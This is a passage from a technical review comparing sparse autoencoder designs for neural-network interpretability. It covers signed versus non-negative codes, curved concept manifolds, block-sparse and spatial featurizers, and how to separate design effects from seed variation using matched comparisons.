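All the SAEs had the same width for a given model, which favours AbsTopK. A TopK SAE with twice as many latents can compute everything that an AbsTopK SAE can. For each signed latent, it needs one latent with the same weights and bias and another with their signs reversed. One of each pair has a pre-activation equal to the absolute value of the signed latent's pre-activation, so the k largest are the same in both designs. AbsTopK's advantages are that it needs one latent instead of two for a two-sided concept and keeps the two sides together.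 A comparison with a TopK SAE of twice the width would show how much of the improvement in reconstruction comes from the extra directions.

#### The case for non-negative codes

Opposite directions can represent unrelated features. In the earlier example of h = f₁ − f₂, two ReLU latents represent the features separately. An AbsTopK latent would be positive for one feature and negative for the other, so the two would look like opposite ends of a single scale.

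Opposites in meaning may also be separate features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two latents at opposite ends of the temperatures a model represents, one for cold weather and its effects and the other for extreme heat and its effects. The model may represent them separately because snow and heatstroke have little in common apart from their relation to temperature. But the example doesn't establish this, since a non-negative SAE would have had to keep them apart in any case.

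A signed SAE can merge such features even when their directions are not exactly opposite. If they are 150° apart, a single axis can pass within 15° of one direction and within 15° of the reverse of the other, so a signed latent along it reconstructs 93% of either feature's squared length. Merging them would help when the dictionary has too few latents. But when both features are present at equal strength, their contributions along that axis cancel and the merged latent is zero.

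Allowing negative codes also makes it harder to determine which features produced an input, as the example of three directions 120° apart showed. Hindupur and colleagues kept SpaDE's codes non-negative for a related reason. They wanted to explain each input as a sum of positive contributions.

Nelson and colleagues disagree, arguing that pairs of opposite directions waste half of the dictionary and that such high similarity makes it harder to prove that codes are unique. Their design, which uses AbsTopK, had lower error than TopK and gave more consistent results between training runs, although AbsTopK was not the only change. The objection about similarity is weaker for non-negative codes, because a direction and its opposite cannot replace each other in reconstructing an input.

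Some axes probably are two-sided. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite dense latents, which are good evidence for this, but those pairs are a small part of the dictionary. A cautious approach is to train a wide non-negative SAE, find pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions, and read the inputs that activate each. If the meanings are also opposite, the pair can be treated as one axis. If this holds for many pairs, AbsTopK is worth trying, as is the sign-aware gated design if the number of active latents should vary between inputs.

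### Curved concepts

Some concepts vary continuously along a curve or surface, called a manifold. Days of the week, for example, form a loop because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of days, ages, temperatures and colours in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Gradually moving an activation vector from one value's average position to the next value's changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these arrangements.

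#### How latents cover a circle

Two latents can span the plane of a unit circle centred on the origin, but with non-negative activations they can reconstruct only the points in the wedge between their directions. Three latents spaced 120° apart in that plane can reconstruct every point on the circle, with at most two active at a time.

If the sparsity budget allows only one active latent for the circle, the SAE has to place latents around it, each covering an arc. Four equally spaced latents leave an average of 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5% and twelve leave about 2%. Someone reading the twelve latents one by one would see separate detectors, although the concept is a single loop and the division comes from the SAE's design.

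Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant latents overlap.

They prove that an SAE can capture a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if reconstruction error is low, k decoder directions span that subspace, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane (k = 2), the limit is 1/3. The proof assumes an ideal method for choosing codes, so a trained encoder may do worse.

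#### What the SAEs did

Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with k near 4, while lower values shattered them and higher values diluted them. Relaxing the sparsity constraint can therefore make a curved concept harder to read even as reconstruction improves.

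They trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variance. The total explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, then levelled off, so they concluded that the SAEs were diluting the manifolds.

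That result averages over designs, so it does not show which design was best. The designs did divide the space around the days of the week differently. TopK's latents separated regions by angle and L1's separated them with flat boundaries, as the derivation of receptive fields predicts. For years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. The label "years ending in 7" would accurately describe one of the last-digit latents but would not indicate a timeline.

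If an SAE fragments a manifold but reconstructs it well, the manifold is still present in the codes, and the problem is to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. For each pair of latents, it estimates whether one being active makes the other more or less likely to be active, with all other latents held fixed. The links are positive between latents that capture a manifold together, negative between latents that shatter it, and mixed in the case of dilution.

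Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising model with four other measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often one latent is active given another grouped the latents most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions, an obvious first choice, grouped them less clearly. In a BatchTopK SAE, the Ising model also revealed a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracked measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Nine latents is a small test, and the researchers describe grouping after training as a workaround, since diluted latents blur the pattern of links.

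#### Making a block of directions the unit

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the grouping into the design. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the latents into equal-sized blocks and apply sparsity to the blocks. In the simplest version, the encoder is linear and the activation function keeps the k blocks whose values have the greatest length, √(z₁² + z₂² + …). Values within a block can be positive or negative.

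A block of two values can represent the circle as (cos t, sin t). This vector has length 1 at every point on the circle, so the block stays active while its values record the position. Applying a ReLU to each value would preserve only a quarter of the circle. The block also has to switch on and off as a whole. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that if each value could switch separately, the block would break up into ordinary one-dimensional latents.

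Another version replaces the fixed k with a group form of the L1 penalty. It multiplies a block of length r by 1 − θ/r, or sets it to zero if r is below θ. With θ = 0.5, the block (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.7, 3.6), which has length 4.5. Like the ordinary L1 penalty, this shrinks the values, but it preserves their ratio and so the position on the manifold. A third version makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the transpose of the decoder as the encoder.

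*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) tests the method on data made by summing planted manifolds. Individual blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of the manifolds they matched, out of a possible 99%. A TopK SAE explained about 53%, using its best group of as many latents as a block contains. Because the planted data follows the block-sparse assumption, this test shows that the method works when the assumption is true, but not that real models satisfy it.

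On the vision model DINOv3, block-sparse featurizers described activation vectors more compactly than SAEs did. Each block had 16 directions but rarely used more than about four effective dimensions, and the average was between two and four. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional, but this does not quite follow, because a block can also combine several one-dimensional features that often occur together. Training for sparsity favors using one active block over several, just as it leads ordinary SAEs to merge features.

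The better evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Fel and colleagues generated images of curves at known angles and found one block that tracked the angle continuously through a full turn. Part of the block repeated every 180°, which could explain why some of the neurons respond to a curve at two opposite angles. Because the experimenters chose the angles, the concept's shape did not depend on the featurizer.

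The user still has to choose the block size, and cannot do so by reconstruction error because larger blocks nearly always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues chose the size that gave the shortest description for a given accuracy. They do not expect block sparsity to suit every domain.

### Concepts that cover a region of an image

An SAE for a vision model encodes each patch of an image separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows latents, such as ones for grass and staircases, that are active on some patches of an object but not others. The paper attributes these gaps partly to the training loss, which is a sum over patches and would be the same if the patches were shuffled. The loss therefore doesn't reward using the same latent on neighbouring patches. In DINOv2, however, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation vector better than the same number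 of random patches from the same image.

The proposed alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part, which encodes what the smooth part leaves unexplained. The loss encourages neighbouring patches to have similar smooth codes and contrasting local codes. The activation function can be ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK.

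Spatial-SAE was compared with a standard SAE on image-like data with planted features, in 300 matched comparisons for each activation function. Its latents matched the true features better in every comparison for TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% for JumpReLU and in 85.7% for ReLU. It reconstructed the data better in every JumpReLU comparison but worse in every comparison for the other three activation functions. Part of the gain in detecting features came from the spatial terms in the loss, which improved F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points over the same two-part design without them.

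On DINOv2 activations, the best TopK latent for each labelled class reached an average of 57.5% of a supervised classifier's F1 score with a standard SAE and 65.4% with Spatial-SAE. However, Spatial-SAE explained less of the variance than the standard SAE, by 11 percentage points for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 37 for the finest detail.

All four activation functions gave better results with the spatial design on DINOv2, so changing the activation function alone is unlikely to fix this kind of fragmentation. However, Spatial-SAE computes a patch's smooth code without using that patch, so an active smooth latent is evidence about the patch's surroundings and not necessarily about what the model represents there. The design is therefore better suited to mapping objects in an image than to explaining what the model computes from one patch.

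### Matching the design to the concept

The table lists the signs of each failure and the designs with some evidence or a clear argument in their favour.

| Concept | Sign of failure | Design that copes |
|---|---|---|
| Lies between other concepts | At every sparsity level, its best latent is also active on neighbouring concepts | SpaDE if the concepts exclude one another; otherwise, several half-space latents read together |
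| Has more dimensions than others | TopK's error is much higher on its inputs than on average | ReLU or JumpReLU; BatchTopK may also work if k is high enough |
| Two ends of one axis | Two latents have nearly opposite decoder directions and opposite meanings | AbsTopK or the sign-aware gated design |
| Unrelated features in opposite directions | A signed latent's positive and negative examples have nothing in common | Any of the five non-negative designs |
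| Follows a curve or surface | Many latents each cover part of one continuous range | Block-sparse featurizers, or grouping an SAE's latents after training |
| Covers a region of an image | A latent's activation map has holes inside the object | Spatial-SAE, if the loss of fine detail is acceptable |

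## Judging whether a recovered direction comes from the model or from the design

Planted and labelled concepts let researchers check a design against a known answer. Most users have no such answer. They have two SAEs that disagree, and the cause could be the activation function, the random weights each SAE started from, or a difference in sparsity, width or training. Separating these causes takes five steps:

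1. Fix the model, layer and training text, and give every design the same dictionary width, training compute and measured L0.
2. Train at least three SAEs per design, each with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.
3. Pair the latents of every two SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and count the share of latents whose similarity exceeds a cut-off.
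4. Compare the share for SAEs of different designs with the share for SAEs of the same design.
5. Intervene on the model to test whether the latents that several designs found, and those that only one found, affect its output.

### Why the seed baseline matters

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE of design A and one of design B, and 47% of their latents match. It would be tempting to blame the designs for the other 53%. Training three SAEs of each could show that this is wrong. All the percentages in this table are invented:

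| Case | A with A | B with B | A with B | Most A with B could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design matters little | 50% | 48% | 47% | 49% |
| Design matters a lot | 85% | 80% | 47% | 82% |
| B is less reliable than A | 81% | 36% | 54% | 54% |

In the first case, changing the design has little more effect than changing the seed. In the second case, the same 47% is strong evidence that the designs learn different directions.

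The last column is the geometric mean of the two same-design figures, which is an upper limit on the expected number of matches between runs of different designs. Suppose direction i appears in a run of design A with probability pᵢ and in a run of design B with probability qᵢ, independently of other runs. The expected number of matches is Σpᵢ² between two runs of A, Σqᵢ² between two runs of B, and Σpᵢqᵢ between one of each. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum cannot exceed the geometric mean of the other two, and it equals that mean only if both designs recover the same directions in the same proportions.

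The third case fits this description. Each SAE has 1,000 latents, and both designs can find the same 1,000 directions, but A finds each one with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. Latents that find none of these directions have no match. B differs from A only in missing more of these directions, which is enough to make the two look very different in any single comparison.

Likewise, a single latent that appears in one SAE of design A and in none of design B is weak evidence that the designs differ, unless it also appears in A's other runs.

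SAEs of different designs should not share starting weights, because that can make them agree more. Archetypal SAEs tie decoder directions to the training data, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to shared starting weights.

### Counting matches

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents between autoencoders. The algorithm gives each latent exactly one partner and maximises the total similarity. They run it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and count a latent as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

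*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a matching rule that takes less compute. For each latent, it finds the most similar decoder direction in the other SAE, and several latents can have the same partner. Requiring one-to-one matches left the set of matched latents almost unchanged.

Choosing the cut-off takes more care than choosing the algorithm. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45° apart. A unit direction with a component of 0.3 along some unrelated feature can have a similarity of 0.95 with the correct direction. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore miss much of the mixing that too low an L0 causes. Repeating the count at 0.9 would show whether the matches are close.

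### How much seeds disagree

Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of them shared only 42% of their latents, and about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30%.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears with a new seed. They also compared designs at a width of 16,384 latents. These are their results at similar L0:

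| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Worse reconstruction does not fully explain why ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explained similar shares of the variance (86.2% and 85.6%), but 62% of the TopK latents were stable, compared with 76% of the ReLU latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for L1-trained ReLU and gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

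Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite. Among the seven designs they compared on Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK agreed most across seeds, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired TopK latents. However, they tuned each design for the highest agreement instead of matching L0, and they averaged similarity over all latents instead of counting those above a cut-off. Many latents in their L1 SAE were rarely active, and rare latents agreed least in every design they examined closely. Differences in how many latents are rare or dead could therefore explain much of the conflict. Reporting agreement separately for rare and common latents would make such studies easier to compare.

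Agreement between seeds is a poor guide to choosing k. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising k made TopK SAEs agree less, as did Paulo and Belrose, so choosing the most reproducible SAE would favour a low k. But *Sparse but Wrong* shows, in experiments on planted data, how a low k can give every latent the wrong direction, and an error that lowers the training loss can recur in every run.

Low agreement between runs doesn't prove that latents are wrong either. When Song and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 160 latents on data with 80 planted features, its directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, each run can represent the same features with a different selection of good directions.

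Some disagreement between seeds also comes from different choices of axes within the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable latents also accounted well for those of other seeds. This is weaker evidence than the planted result because the unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, about 60% of the whole space, and many different sets of features could fit in a subspace that large.

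### Making seeds agree

Some methods directly reduce the disagreement between seeds. *Aligned Training* reports more similar dictionaries across seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. When the decoder directions have unit length, the decoder's total size is fixed, so the penalty acts only on the encoder.

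On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that three seeds had in common from under 2% to about 35%. But it left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive at k = 40, so the number of shared latents rose much less sharply, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. The starting share was also far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a larger Pythia model, so the unpenalised SAEs may have been unusually unstable.

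Jedryszek and Crook then tried steering the model by adding decoder directions to its activation vectors. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's described meaning. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty, but they could steer only with latents that had a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those as failures lowers the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%, which removes most of the gain.

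Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this directly, but they leave that to future work. Until someone does it, the result is a reason to try narrower dictionaries before adding a new penalty.

### Larger dictionaries split and recombine latents

SAEs being compared need the same width because width changes what the latents represent, even within one design. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) showed this by moving latents between L1 SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2. Some latents from a larger SAE reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error when added to it, so they carried information it lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and were useful only as replacements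 for its latents.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 separated the two groups fairly well. When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below that threshold. One of them was active on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

Some replacement latents resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own latent and activate only one, which is sparser but adds no new information.

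They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to look for such combinations. This meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it also favors sparse solutions. Its results show that many latents can be broken down further, but not that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts. They are still strong enough to reject the idea that some width gives the single correct dictionary. A conclusion about designs should therefore hold at two or more widths.

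### Matching sparsity and training

L0 is harder to match for designs with a penalty weight. Leask and colleagues point out that the original JumpReLU evaluation picked the SAEs closest to a target L0, and so compared designs at clearly different sparsity levels. Bhalla and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting JumpReLU's target L0 to the k of their other designs. The best L0 may also differ between designs, so a comparison should cover several values, all above the range that the decoder-similarity check rules out.

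A comparison between autoencoders with different L0 can still support a finding that holds in both. *WriteSAE* (2026) reports that latents trained on a recurrent model's internal state fell into the same two classes with BatchTopK at an L0 of 32 and with JumpReLU at an L0 of 1,142. This makes the division less likely to be an artifact of BatchTopK. But the number of latents in each class changed several-fold, and that change can't be attributed to the activation function because L0 was also 36 times higher.

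The effects of too little training data can also be mistaken for effects of design. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens, and scores on several other tests were as likely to fall as to rise with more data.

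*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists SAE releases for small Pythia models with training budgets of 8.2 billion tokens, 2 billion tokens or an unstated amount. Anyone comparing latents across these published releases would mix differences in training with differences in design.

### Testing directions on the model

To test whether GPT-2 uses the shared (stable) and unshared (unstable) latents, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents of each kind from reconstructions of its activations and measured the damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one to remove a similar amount of activity. Deleting the stable latents did far more damage on both measures.

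The same test works across designs. It compares the effect of deleting latents that both designs found with the effect of deleting latents that recur across seeds in only one design, using groups matched for activation frequency and typical value. If deleting the second group clearly changes the model's predictions, the other design has probably missed or split something that the model uses.

However, such a test cannot show that a direction is the right unit. Suppose a model uses one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). The directions in a dictionary rotated by 45° also affect the output, because each contains part of both features. Only changes along the correct axes alter one behaviour at a time, so interventions should measure side effects as well as the intended effect.

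Latents with readable explanations still need to be checked across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found latents with high-scoring explanations that had no counterpart under another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some latents still received high scores. Comparing seeds exposed the problem, because very few of those latents were stable.

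### The test on words with several meanings

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an SAE separates the meanings of a word such as "space". It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences containing the same word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. An SAE is correct on a pair if the word's most active latent is the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning is different. On GPT-2 Small, ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

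The ranking is a weak comparison of activation functions. L0 was 531 for ReLU, between 729 and 831 for JumpReLU, and about 190 and 383 for two of the TopK settings, all in a model with 768 dimensions. These codes are far denser than those people normally interpret. In one appendix caption, JumpReLU also ranks above both other designs, which contradicts the main text.

An SAE whose top latent never changed would get an F1 score of 0.67, because it would be right on every same-meaning pair and wrong on every different-meaning pair. The Gemma Scope SAE that Minegishi and colleagues tested scored 0.60, below this baseline, and the best of the three public SAEs scored only 0.73. The test also looks only at the top latent, so it ignores any others that distinguish the meanings. Testing for distinctions that reconstruction error does not measure is a good idea, but this experiment gives little reason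 to prefer ReLU.

### What releases and benchmarks use

Two large public releases, Gemma Scope and the 2026 SAEs for Qwen3, use JumpReLU. The developers of the Qwen3 SAEs cited JumpReLU's earlier results. *Sparse but Wrong* treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. Leask and colleagues consider the resource-intensive search for a target L0 a drawback of JumpReLU.

Gemma Scope covers many layers and widths, but it cannot show how much SAEs vary between seeds. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. The number of latents is also not a count of the model's features. According to Shi and colleagues, the release includes a warning that many latents probably overlap.

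Ghosh and colleagues describe SAEBench as the standard benchmark. It combines reconstruction with seven other kinds of test, including finding labelled concepts, explaining latents automatically and changing one attribute of an output without disturbing others. They used its settings to train ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Their results on small samples show the limit of such a suite, since two SAEs can have similar scores but share very few latents.

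Shi and colleagues point out that the older gated and TopK studies differed in how they matched width, measured fidelity and handled dead latents. We therefore can't rank gated against TopK by comparing the gains over ReLU that each study reported.

### Better approximations or different concepts

Some researchers see the newer designs mainly as better ways to compute the same sparse code, as Zhu and colleagues' derivation of JumpReLU and TopK suggests. The seed results partly fit this view because TopK and BatchTopK have nearly the same stability and reconstruction, and the latents that vary most between seeds affect the model's predictions least. Blind raters also found little difference in interpretability between gated and L1 latents. If all the designs compute the same code, the best one is whichever reconstructs activations most accurately at a given L0.

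The main weakness of this argument is the ranking rule, because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct planted data better than the correct one when L0 is too low. Two designs could also be equally stable and still learn different directions.

Others argue that designs with similar scores can reveal different concepts. The best evidence is Hindupur and colleagues' experiment with planted clusters, in which the shape of each cluster predicted which designs would fail on it. Evidence from language models is much weaker. Ghosh and colleagues show that autoencoders with similar scores can learn different latents, but the differences in their experiment came from the amount of data. Many other reported differences between designs were not compared with the variation between random seeds.

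The two views predict different results in a properly matched comparison. If the designs approximate the same code, agreement between them should be close to the geometric mean of each design's agreement across seeds, and the unmatched latents should be mostly rare ones with little effect on the model. If the designs reveal different concepts, some latents should recur in nearly every run of one design and almost no run of another, and deleting them should change the model's predictions. The main results of the three seed studies measure agreement within each design but not between designs, so they can't show which view is right. Applying Gerasimov and colleagues' method to matched SAEs of different designs could.
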